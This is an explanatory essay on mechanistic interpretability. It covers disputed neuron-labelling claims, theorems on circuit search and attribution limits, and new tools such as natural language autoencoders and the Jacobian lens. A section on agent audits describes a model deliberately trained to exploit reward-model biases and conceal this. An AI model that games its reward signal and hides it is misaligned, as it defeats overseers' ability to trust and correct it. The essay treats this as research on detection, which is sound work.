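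Cammarata himself says in a footnote on the Qwen figures that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations the researcher counts. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looked more closely at some small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That is a different question from whether they have one job, and the change moves the result by 7 points, more than the sampling error in the GPT-2 XL estimate. In the 2023 project, changing only the test passages moved the result from 1.7% to 0.2%.

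Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure the same thing, though many readers took the essay to mean that the readable share of neurons had risen from one to the other. The figures describe different models, one is a share of neurons and the other a share of poles, and the tools that wrote the descriptions were three years apart. The 2023 test required a description to predict a neuron's activations token by token, while the 2026 test required the neuron to have one main job. If that job accounts for 40% of the variation in a neuron's activations, even a perfect description of it could reach a correlation of only about 0.63, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test but might still pass the 2026 one.

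The 1.7% and 70% figures are closer to a fair comparison because both are for GPT-2 XL. Its neurons haven't changed since 2019, so the whole difference must come from better tools and a different scoring rule. Scoring new descriptions of the same neurons by the 2023 rule would show how much of the difference comes from each.

### How other researchers took it

The most excited reactions came from people outside interpretability. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Ball was more guarded in his Hyperdimensional newsletter essay, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he warned that Cammarata might well be wrong, or right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them. Specialists were less excited, and one commenter summed up the view of interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao,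 as "it's... fine".

Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

He also doubts that labels can give a complete picture. In his example from Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The objection is serious because knowing what each neuron represents isn't enough to know what the neurons do together. Cammarata would presumably answer that researchers can also trace the circuits between labelled neurons, but they would then have to explain the combinations as well as the individual neurons.

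*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how a model works.

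Goodfire, which was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026 according to IBTimes UK, also has a commercial interest in the answer, which is a reason to give more weight to tests that other people can repeat.

### Tests that don't rely on one person's judgement

Some of the evidence predates the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, meaning that a similarly small number of them accounts for most of a behaviour. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to an answer and kept those that contributed most. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that handled steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing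 these groups changed the answer.

This removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, that circuits made of neurons would be too large to read. Neurons are also part of the model, so they avoid the problem of different random seeds. But people may be unable to say what the neurons mean even in a small circuit, so sparseness makes labelling worthwhile without showing that it will succeed.

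The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, though they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

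AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron tested, and a second model had to predict the neuron's behaviour from the description alone. The second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. Switching the neuron off made its own model's predictions worse, and putting in the second model's imitation of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

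This is much better evidence than a judgement that a neuron responds to only one thing, but the comparison with random text is a fairly easy test. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the description wrongly predicts this for 5% of the others, there would be about fifty false alarms for every real case. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would be a harder test than random ones. Someone who can write text that activates a neuron very strongly has found what it mainly responds to, but may have missed what it responds to only rarely. Tigges and colleagues report a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

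The first detailed criticism was about sparseness rather than labels. In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that all the sparseness figures in Goodfire's paper come from one model and leave out an expert that is always on. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept in the chosen experts. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Among ordinary models, which use all their neurons for every token, bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

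| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At five seconds per label, a person would need almost 400 hours to take in the 286,000 labels for a single token. Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred neurons because they explained one narrow behaviour, whereas these figures are for keeping nearly everything the model does. Clean neurons would therefore make it much easier to explain a particular answer, but AI agents would still have to do most of the reading for a whole model.

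In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a fellow in a research programme at Anthropic, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it is polysemantic if judged by its inputs. But its effect on the output is the same in both cases, because it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that the neurons behind a fact usually stand for concepts related to it, although making the model get the fact wrong often requires changing many of them. An existing automated description of the John neuron covered only what activates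 it and didn't mention "John", which suggests that some neurons have looked unreadable because researchers didn't describe their effect on the output.

Even if neurons are readable, other parts of the model may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but not in the neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons all write to a stream that is only 1,600 numbers wide, so their outputs have to overlap. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but might still need dictionaries, or something like them, for the information that passes between layers. They would also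 need a separate explanation of the attention heads.

### What would settle the question

The strongest test would be to use the labels alone to predict what a model does. Tigges and colleagues have done this for single neurons, mostly where they fire strongly. In a decisive version, the researchers would finalize the labels before someone else chose the texts.

The tester would first apply Gao's substitution test to every neuron in a layer, including weak activations, and then to several layers at once, because small errors that are harmless in one neuron could add up across thousands. The result could be reported as OpenAI did for its GPT-4 dictionary, by estimating how much less computing power would be needed to train a model as good as the one with substitutions. The tester would then repeat the test with labels for random combinations of neurons and for a model with random weights.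 If these labels did nearly as well as the original ones, readable labels would be as weak a sign of understanding as they turned out to be for autoencoders.

The texts used to test a label matter as much as the scoring method. testingthewaters (2026) says in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside a model's training data. A label that holds on ordinary web text may fail in those situations, so the test should include unusual prompts. For these prompts, the labels should predict how the model will answer and which neurons someone would have to change to get a different answer.

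If labelling succeeded on a model of commercial size, it would justify predicting earlier dates for when individual answers can be explained, and give detection tools named parts to work with. If the labels worked only for strong activations on familiar text, Cammarata would be right about what most neurons mainly do, and Nanda would still be right that this leaves room for something dangerous. inneratom-ai has said it will publish a labelling study of the 90% claim.

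## Mathematical limits on explanation

Even if every neuron had a reliable label, researchers would still have to work out which neurons together produce a given behaviour. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about how hard that search is and how far researchers can trust its results. Unlike an experiment, a theorem can cover methods that nobody has invented yet, but it applies only where its assumptions hold. Much of the debate is about whether trained models and ordinary research meet those assumptions.

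### Searching for a circuit

Finding a circuit means deciding which of a network's components belong to it. With n components, there are 2ⁿ possible choices. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example small enough to search by hand. The network has six components and two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1, and 0 otherwise.

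| Component | What it outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | y |
| 2 and 3 | x |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x and y differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, and so do 4 and 5, so the whole network outputs y. A circuit is any subset of the components that also outputs y for all four combinations of inputs. Of the 2⁶ = 64 subsets, 16 are circuits. The smallest contains only component 1.

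Each extra component doubles the number of subsets. Twenty components have just over a million subsets, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that checked a billion subsets every second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to check them all.

A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of options. The number of routes across a city grows exponentially with its size, but a satnav finds the shortest one in moments because it can rule out most of the others without examining them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) examined whether the search for circuits allows a similar shortcut. They studied multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons. For many versions of the problem, they proved that no shortcut works on every network unless P = NP, which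 most computer scientists believe is false.

In the local version, the researcher looks for a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly, but a fast method that always found one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. "Fast" here means that the time grows as a fixed power of the network's size, such as n² or n³, and not exponentially. Nobody has proved whether such a method exists, but most computer scientists think it doesn't.

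In the global version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, so even checking a proposed circuit is hard. A network with 100 on-off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, and a single mismatch disqualifies the circuit. The global problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be even harder. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that several standard guarantees of an approximate answer are unattainable.

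They did find that a more modest goal, a *quasi-minimal* circuit, is easy to reach. Such a circuit works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. Researchers line up the components and imagine removing them one by one. The network works before the first removal and fails after the last, so one of the removals must break it. They can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about eight tests for 144 attention heads. But the resulting circuit may still contain a hundred heads that do nothing useful.

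Many practical methods use a greedy search, which tries removing each component in turn and keeps every removal that leaves the behaviour intact. On the six-component network this takes six tests instead of 64. The search removes only component 6, because removing any one of the other five changes the output, so it returns five components when one would be enough. To shrink the set further it would have to remove two at once, such as 2 and 3, but trying every pair, then every group of three, and so on again requires exponentially many tests.

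The most common reply is that these results concern the worst case. The proofs show that hard networks exist, but not that the networks developers train are among them. Training might favour simpler structures, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Their proofs also don't cover transformers directly, but transformers contain perceptron layers, so their worst case is unlikely to be easier.

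Researchers rarely need the smallest circuit. If 26 heads would explain a behaviour, a circuit of 30 is nearly as useful. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model, so examining ten times as many places takes about a hundred times as much computation. This is consistent with the theorem, because finding a circuit quickly is much easier than guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

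Hadad and colleagues show that some guarantees are still possible. They used a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a continuous range, whereas ordinary tests check only a sample. With it, they found circuits in standard image networks that provably stay close to the full network under every small change to the image within a set range. Circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes. The result weakens the claim that reliable circuits are unattainable, but it also gives another reason to distrust the circuits researchers usually publish. However, each proof takes a lot of computation, and these image networks are far simpler than a commercial language model.

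### When several explanations pass the same test

In the six-component network, component 1 gives the right output on its own, and so does any pair that combines component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5. That makes five circuits, each of which stops working if any component is removed. One researcher could find components 2 and 4, a circuit whose output always matches the network's, while a colleague could find 3 and 5, which shares no components with the first.

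Statisticians call something *identifiable* if the evidence allows only one answer. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that they trained small networks on toy tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

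A network for the logic function *exclusive or* shows how both can happen. The function gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This invented network computes it with four neurons:

p = ReLU(x + y)

q = ReLU(x + y − 1)

r = ReLU(x − y)

s = ReLU(y − x)

The network adds up p − 2q + r + s and answers 1 if the total is above ½.

| x, y | p | q | r | s | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
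| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only p and q, or only r and s, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every answer is still right. The pair p and q computes "at least one, but not both", and the pair r and s computes "x without y, or y without x". Both pairs pass a test of whether the circuit reproduces the network's answers.

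Removing one neuron at a time would mislead a researcher here. Only removing q changes an answer, so q looks essential, even though r and s can do the job without it.

The pair p and q also has more than one interpretation. Neuron p is on when at least one input is 1, and q is on when both are. A researcher could describe the last step as "p and not q" or as "exactly one of p and q". These descriptions differ only when q is on and p is off. No input produces that state, so testing on real inputs can't decide between them. But if the researcher intervenes and forces p to 0 and q to 1, the total is −2 and the answer is 0, which fits "p and not q" but not the other description.

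Stricter criteria remove some of the ambiguity. A researcher who asks for every route through the network, not just one that is sufficient, will learn that this network has two. But finding every route takes more searching than finding one, which makes the first problem worse.

No test will remove all ambiguity about how to interpret a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a more abstract causal model whose output stays within a chosen error of the circuit's. Because the researcher chooses the level of detail, a circuit always has more than one interpretation, and at one extreme it counts as an interpretation of itself. This is mostly harmless, since different interpretations can both be right, like a street map and a metro map of the same city.

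Differences between explanations matter more when they concern what the model is doing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers must make when looking for a circuit, using only options that a competent researcher could defend. The resulting circuits were not interchangeable, unlike those found earlier by Bayat Makou and colleagues, which looked different but carried out the same computation. Miller and colleagues had already shown that such choices can change a circuit's score, and this result suggests that they can also change the substance of the explanation.

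*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* offers more encouraging evidence. It studies language models from three families answering questions in ordinary language, and tests every subset of the neuron groups that a researcher would have reported as the explanation. Alternative groups were common when a model had low confidence in its answer, but less common when its confidence was high. Ambiguity therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. Unfortunately, the strange answers that people investigate may well be ones in which the model had low confidence.

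Researchers can also ask narrower questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that some questions about a network have a single answer. For example, there is one answer to how much the output changes when a researcher makes a fully specified change to one component, because the researcher controls both the model and the change. But there may be several answers to which circuit produces a behaviour, because if two parallel routes are each enough to produce it, a circuit containing either one will qualify.

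According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), methods that learn a model's features without labelled examples, such as sparse autoencoders, can't identify one correct set of features without further assumptions about how the features are structured. This is true however low their loss is. It may partly explain why autoencoders with different random starting values learn different features.

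*Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state their assumptions and lists those they make when they swap one activation for another. They assume that the components they chose account for every causal route, and that the swap doesn't activate a dormant one. The second assumption can fail in a real model. When researchers disabled the main heads in GPT-2's circuit for names, backup heads took over.

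### Attributing an output to its inputs

Many of the explanations that people receive about AI decisions use *feature attribution* methods rather than circuits. These methods score each input by how much it contributed to the output. (A "feature" here is an input, such as an applicant's income, not a pattern of activations.) SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two of the most widely used. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone who has only these scores may do no better than guess how changing an input would affect the output.

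The theorem applies to every method with two properties that sound desirable. A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline cases. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a *linear* method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a lender's model rates applicants from 0 to 1 using only their income, and the baseline is an income of zero. Two versions of the model both give 0.1 at zero and 0.6 at $50,000, so a complete method has to give income a score of 0.5 in both. But a slightly higher income raises the rating in one version and lowers it in the other. An applicant who learns that income contributed +0.5 therefore can't tell whether earning slightly more would help.

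Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs always exist. For any two behaviours near the case in question, there are two models that differ in exactly that respect and give the input the same score. They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide whether a model has some behaviour. The test's sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the behaviour, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each measured on the model where the test does worst. Then

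specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is the best the theorem allows.

The proof assumes that the input can vary around the case being explained, with at least some of the baseline lying further away. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that have the behaviour in question near the case and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. The scores give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

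This is another worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on ten trained networks for each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Some simpler methods did much better on tables of data, but were no better than guessing on images. The objection that trained networks may be easier to explain than the worst case is therefore weaker here than for circuits.

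The theorem does not apply to other methods. The gradient, the slope of the output at the exact case, reliably shows whether sufficiently small changes matter. People can test larger changes by running the model on them. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a 5% change in ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for ten pixels where an X-ray might have a watermark, but not for every word of a long document.

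Scoring inputs in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs individually can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, where scoring whole groups can succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the goals of interpretability are not impossible, but that researchers need to define the task precisely and may need new methods.

Researchers who study circuits also have reason to be careful, because some of their methods use integrated gradients to rank a model's internal connections. A high rank is a good reason to test a connection by changing it.

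### Exact explanations and short ones

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued informally that a large model has no short summary that covers everything it does. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a similar claim, that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about at least one input.

Rao measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(f) of a model f is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as f on every input. An explanation g is another function, which is supposed to imitate f. The theorem is that if

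K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. The proof takes two lines. If g agreed with f everywhere, the program for g would also be a program for f. It would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

Counting shows that some rules have no short description. A rule that turns three yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output covers eight cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Only 15 strings have three bits or fewer, including the empty one, so at least 241 of the rules need a longer description. As the number of inputs grows, the share of rules with a short description falls towards zero. Training on text full of regularities doesn't pick a rule at random, however, so these proportions may not apply to language models.

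The theorem is also weaker than it may seem, because K(f) can be far smaller than the network itself. If the clock-arithmetic network answered every sum correctly, a one-line program could give identical answers by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 when the result is 113 or more. The network has far more weights than that program has characters. For a language model, K(f) can't be much more than the combined size of the weights and the code that runs them, but nobody knows how much smaller it is, and no general procedure can calculate it.

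The theorem guarantees that a short explanation will make at least one error, but it doesn't show how many errors there must be or how bad they are. If a model outputs probabilities to four decimal places, the error might be 0.0001 on a prompt nobody will ever type. Or it might occur in one of the rare, dangerous cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Rao also shows that an explanation of a limited region can be much simpler than one of the whole model and still be accurate there.

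Finally, an explanation by Rao's definition only has to reproduce the model's outputs. The one-line program for clock arithmetic would be a perfect explanation in this sense, but it doesn't mention rotation, which is how the network gets its answers. The theorem limits short predictions of behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a long account of the mechanism, perhaps one that only other AI systems could read in full.

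### What the theorems threaten

Reverse-engineering a whole model is the goal most at risk from these theorems. Adolfi and colleagues' result on global circuits rules out a fast method that always finds the smallest exact account, and Rao's rules out an exact account much shorter than K(f). Neither limit applies to someone who accepts a long account with a small, measured error. Gao proposes something close to this when he asks for gradually stricter tests, so the theorems don't rule out his programme, though it may not produce an account that a person could hold in mind.

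Non-identifiability is the main obstacle to explaining a single output. Researchers can usually find a circuit that is sufficient for an answer, but they can't assume it is the only one. They can still report that a particular change to the model changed its answer, which may be all a court or developer needs. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also casts doubt on explaining an output with attribution scores alone, and on using those scores to detect whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark.

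The theorems otherwise affect detection the least. A tool can find 95% of planted faults in a blind trial even if its explanation of them isn't unique, short or minimal. The theorems matter when a developer wants to prove that no fault exists, because the proof must cover every possible input, as in the global version of circuit search. They also matter for repairs. If a model had two routes to a deceptive answer, as the exclusive-or network has to its answer, a developer could find and remove one and see no change in behaviour.

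## Whether explanation can keep pace with new models

How long it will take to understand AI models depends on how fast researchers work and how quickly the models change in the meantime, rather than on the mathematical limits on explanation. Amodei calls this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and Sarkar has described a similar race between explanations and model size.

### Two rates of growth

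Suppose a network holds M features and researchers have explained E of them. E doubles e times a year. M doubles m times a year, because developers keep replacing the network with a larger one. After t years the two numbers are E × 2^(et) and M × 2^(mt), and they are equal when

t = log₂(M/E) / (e − m)

By Amodei's figures, researchers have found 30 million features out of a billion, so the total (M) is about 33 times the number found (E). Since log₂ 33 is about 5, the number found has to double about five more times than the total does for researchers to catch up. The rates in this table are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

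| Doublings of E per year | Doublings of M per year | Years to catch up (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | Never |

The answer depends much more on the rates than on the starting point. Starting from the 12 million features that were in use adds a little over a year to the second row, whereas slowing E from two doublings a year to one and a half adds five years.

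Steady doubling is a doubtful assumption. Anthropic's largest published dictionary doubled eight times between 2023 and 2024, from 131,072 features to 33.5 million, but the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 had 30 million. Researchers can add features by using more computation, but adding a feature to a dictionary doesn't mean that anybody understands it yet.

The model also leaves out how features combine. If researchers had to explain every pair of features, the number of pairs would quadruple each time the number of features doubled. In the second row, the target would then grow exactly as fast as the explanations, so researchers would never catch up, instead of catching up in five years. Most pairs probably don't interact, so the actual amount of work lies somewhere between explaining every pair and explaining only single features.

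Another assumption is that explanations stay useful. If developers release three models a year, then at the rates in the second row, researchers keep pace only if about 79% of their explanations carry over from each model to the next. Losing the other 21% three times roughly halves E, which cancels one of its two doublings.

Finally, the formula treats catching up as all or nothing. Amodei points out that each advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose problems, so researchers who never catch up may still find the problems that matter. The two rates also aren't independent, because better AI can speed up both building models and explaining them.

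### Putting activations into words

Anyone who expects E to grow quickly is counting on AI to do most of the work. GPT-4 was bad at labelling neurons in 2023, and Goodfire's agents were much better at it by November 2026. But someone still has to work out what a whole activation represents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe whole activations in English. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs, z, about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared distance

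‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A sparse autoencoder works in a similar way, except that it passes the information through a list of features instead of a piece of text.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the underlying passages. At that stage, the descriptions captured about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after the main training they captured 60–80%.

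This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle invent a private code. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

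They also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model wrote next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house", but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were garbled.

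Evidence from the training data supported one diagnosis. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, long before answering, the model had classified the user as really a Russian speaker. The team then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

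The descriptions also contain many invented claims. For a passage about Korean royal records, one named a particular historical source that the passage never mentioned. Further training didn't make such errors rarer. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred at neighbouring words was more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the passage by reading it, but they had no such check on claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones people want.

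### Agents that run their own investigations

The same team gave these descriptions to an AI agent and asked it to investigate a model with a planted fault. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to get high scores from *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. It had learned from invented documents that reward models share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. It exploited many of these biases and hid this.

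The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the target, chose which activations to inspect, formed hypotheses and wrote a report. It succeeded if it found that the target knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the target's training data, which the team hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Their features picked out individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

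However, agents that could search the text containing the invented documents did well by searching for "reward model", and in that setting the descriptions added nothing. The tool also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. It mainly helped them see what the habits had in common.

This is some evidence that AI can do the tedious part of an investigation, including deciding what to try next. It comes from one planted fault in one small model, so it doesn't give a value for e.

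### The Jacobian lens

A second Anthropic tool from 2026 gives single words instead of paragraphs, and is much cheaper. *Jacobian* is the mathematical name for a table of slopes. Each entry gives how much one number changes when another changes slightly. The researchers nudged the activations at one layer, calculated the effect on the final layer at that word and all later ones, and averaged the slopes over 1,000 prompts:

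J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the table the model uses to choose words, gives every word a score. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging J over prompts removes effects specific to one prompt.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several tests of the lens. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". In another test, the model copied a sentence about a crooked painting after being told to work out 3² − 2 in its head. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the sentence.

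The directions the lens reads account for no more than 10% of the variance in any layer, but the researchers found that this small part has most of the influence on which thought a model reports. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens can read, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest, then swapped in one part or the other at equal strength. Swapping in the readable part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

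The lens still misses much of what happens inside a model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache and colleagues, discusses an experiment in which the Anthropic team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then called the language French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it went on writing in Spanish. The lens doesn't detect whatever kept it writing in Spanish. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

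Nanda's part of the same commentary gives the best outside check. He and two junior researchers reproduced the central findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 short prompts to build the lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer for general readers, also reproduces a small example on an open model. A tool this easy to rebuild could spread to new models quickly. Nanda expects it to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but to give many false positives and miss some important things. He also distinguishes the variables a model stores from the algorithm that computes them, and the lens finds only the variables.

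### Who checks the explanations

Claude models did much of the checking in the study of natural language autoencoders. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the descriptions' claims were true, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus agreed with them, then kept the instructions fixed. Because they tuned the grader on those same reports, the agreement is weaker evidence of accurate grading than agreement on new reports would be. They also told Opus to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which an earlier version of the grader had undervalued. The change seems fair, but it favours agents with tools for examining those internals.

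If AI models write explanations and related models grade them, both may make the same mistakes. Interventions are a better safeguard, since one based on a wrong description of the rabbit would have been unlikely to produce a mouse. Independent replications are also better safeguards, as are discoveries such as the faulty training examples, which anyone with access to the data can read.

People would struggle to take over the checking. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at one layer produces 5 million tokens of text. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 250 hours to finish it. In practice, another model has to summarise the descriptions.

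*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for science in general. It argues that an AI's result, even a verified one, is only potential progress until people can explain it, criticise it and build on it. If AI produces results faster than people can absorb them, the share that anyone understands will fall. E then splits into the number of explanations that AI has found and verified and the number that people understand, which may grow far more slowly. The paper suggests that researchers state whether any human can explain a result, and concentrate on understanding the findings whose failure would do the most harm. For AI models, that would mean leaving most features to automated checks and having people study the few that bear on, say, deception.

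### A target that moves

Findings about one model don't always hold for another. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the mouse description, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its rhyme but Opus 4.6 didn't. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference, because the researchers already knew where Haiku did its planning. The layer also mattered in the audit, where descriptions from just before the middle of the target model mentioned reward models, but descriptions from two-thirds of the way through did not.

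Methods for studying one model carry over to new models more easily than findings about it do. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Training one for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, took a day and a half on 16 processors. An autoencoder trained on one version of a model also seems to work on others derived from it, though the researchers didn't study this carefully. If developers can rebuild their tools for each new model in days, losing the old explanations matters less, but they still have to repeat the slower work of checking the tools' output.

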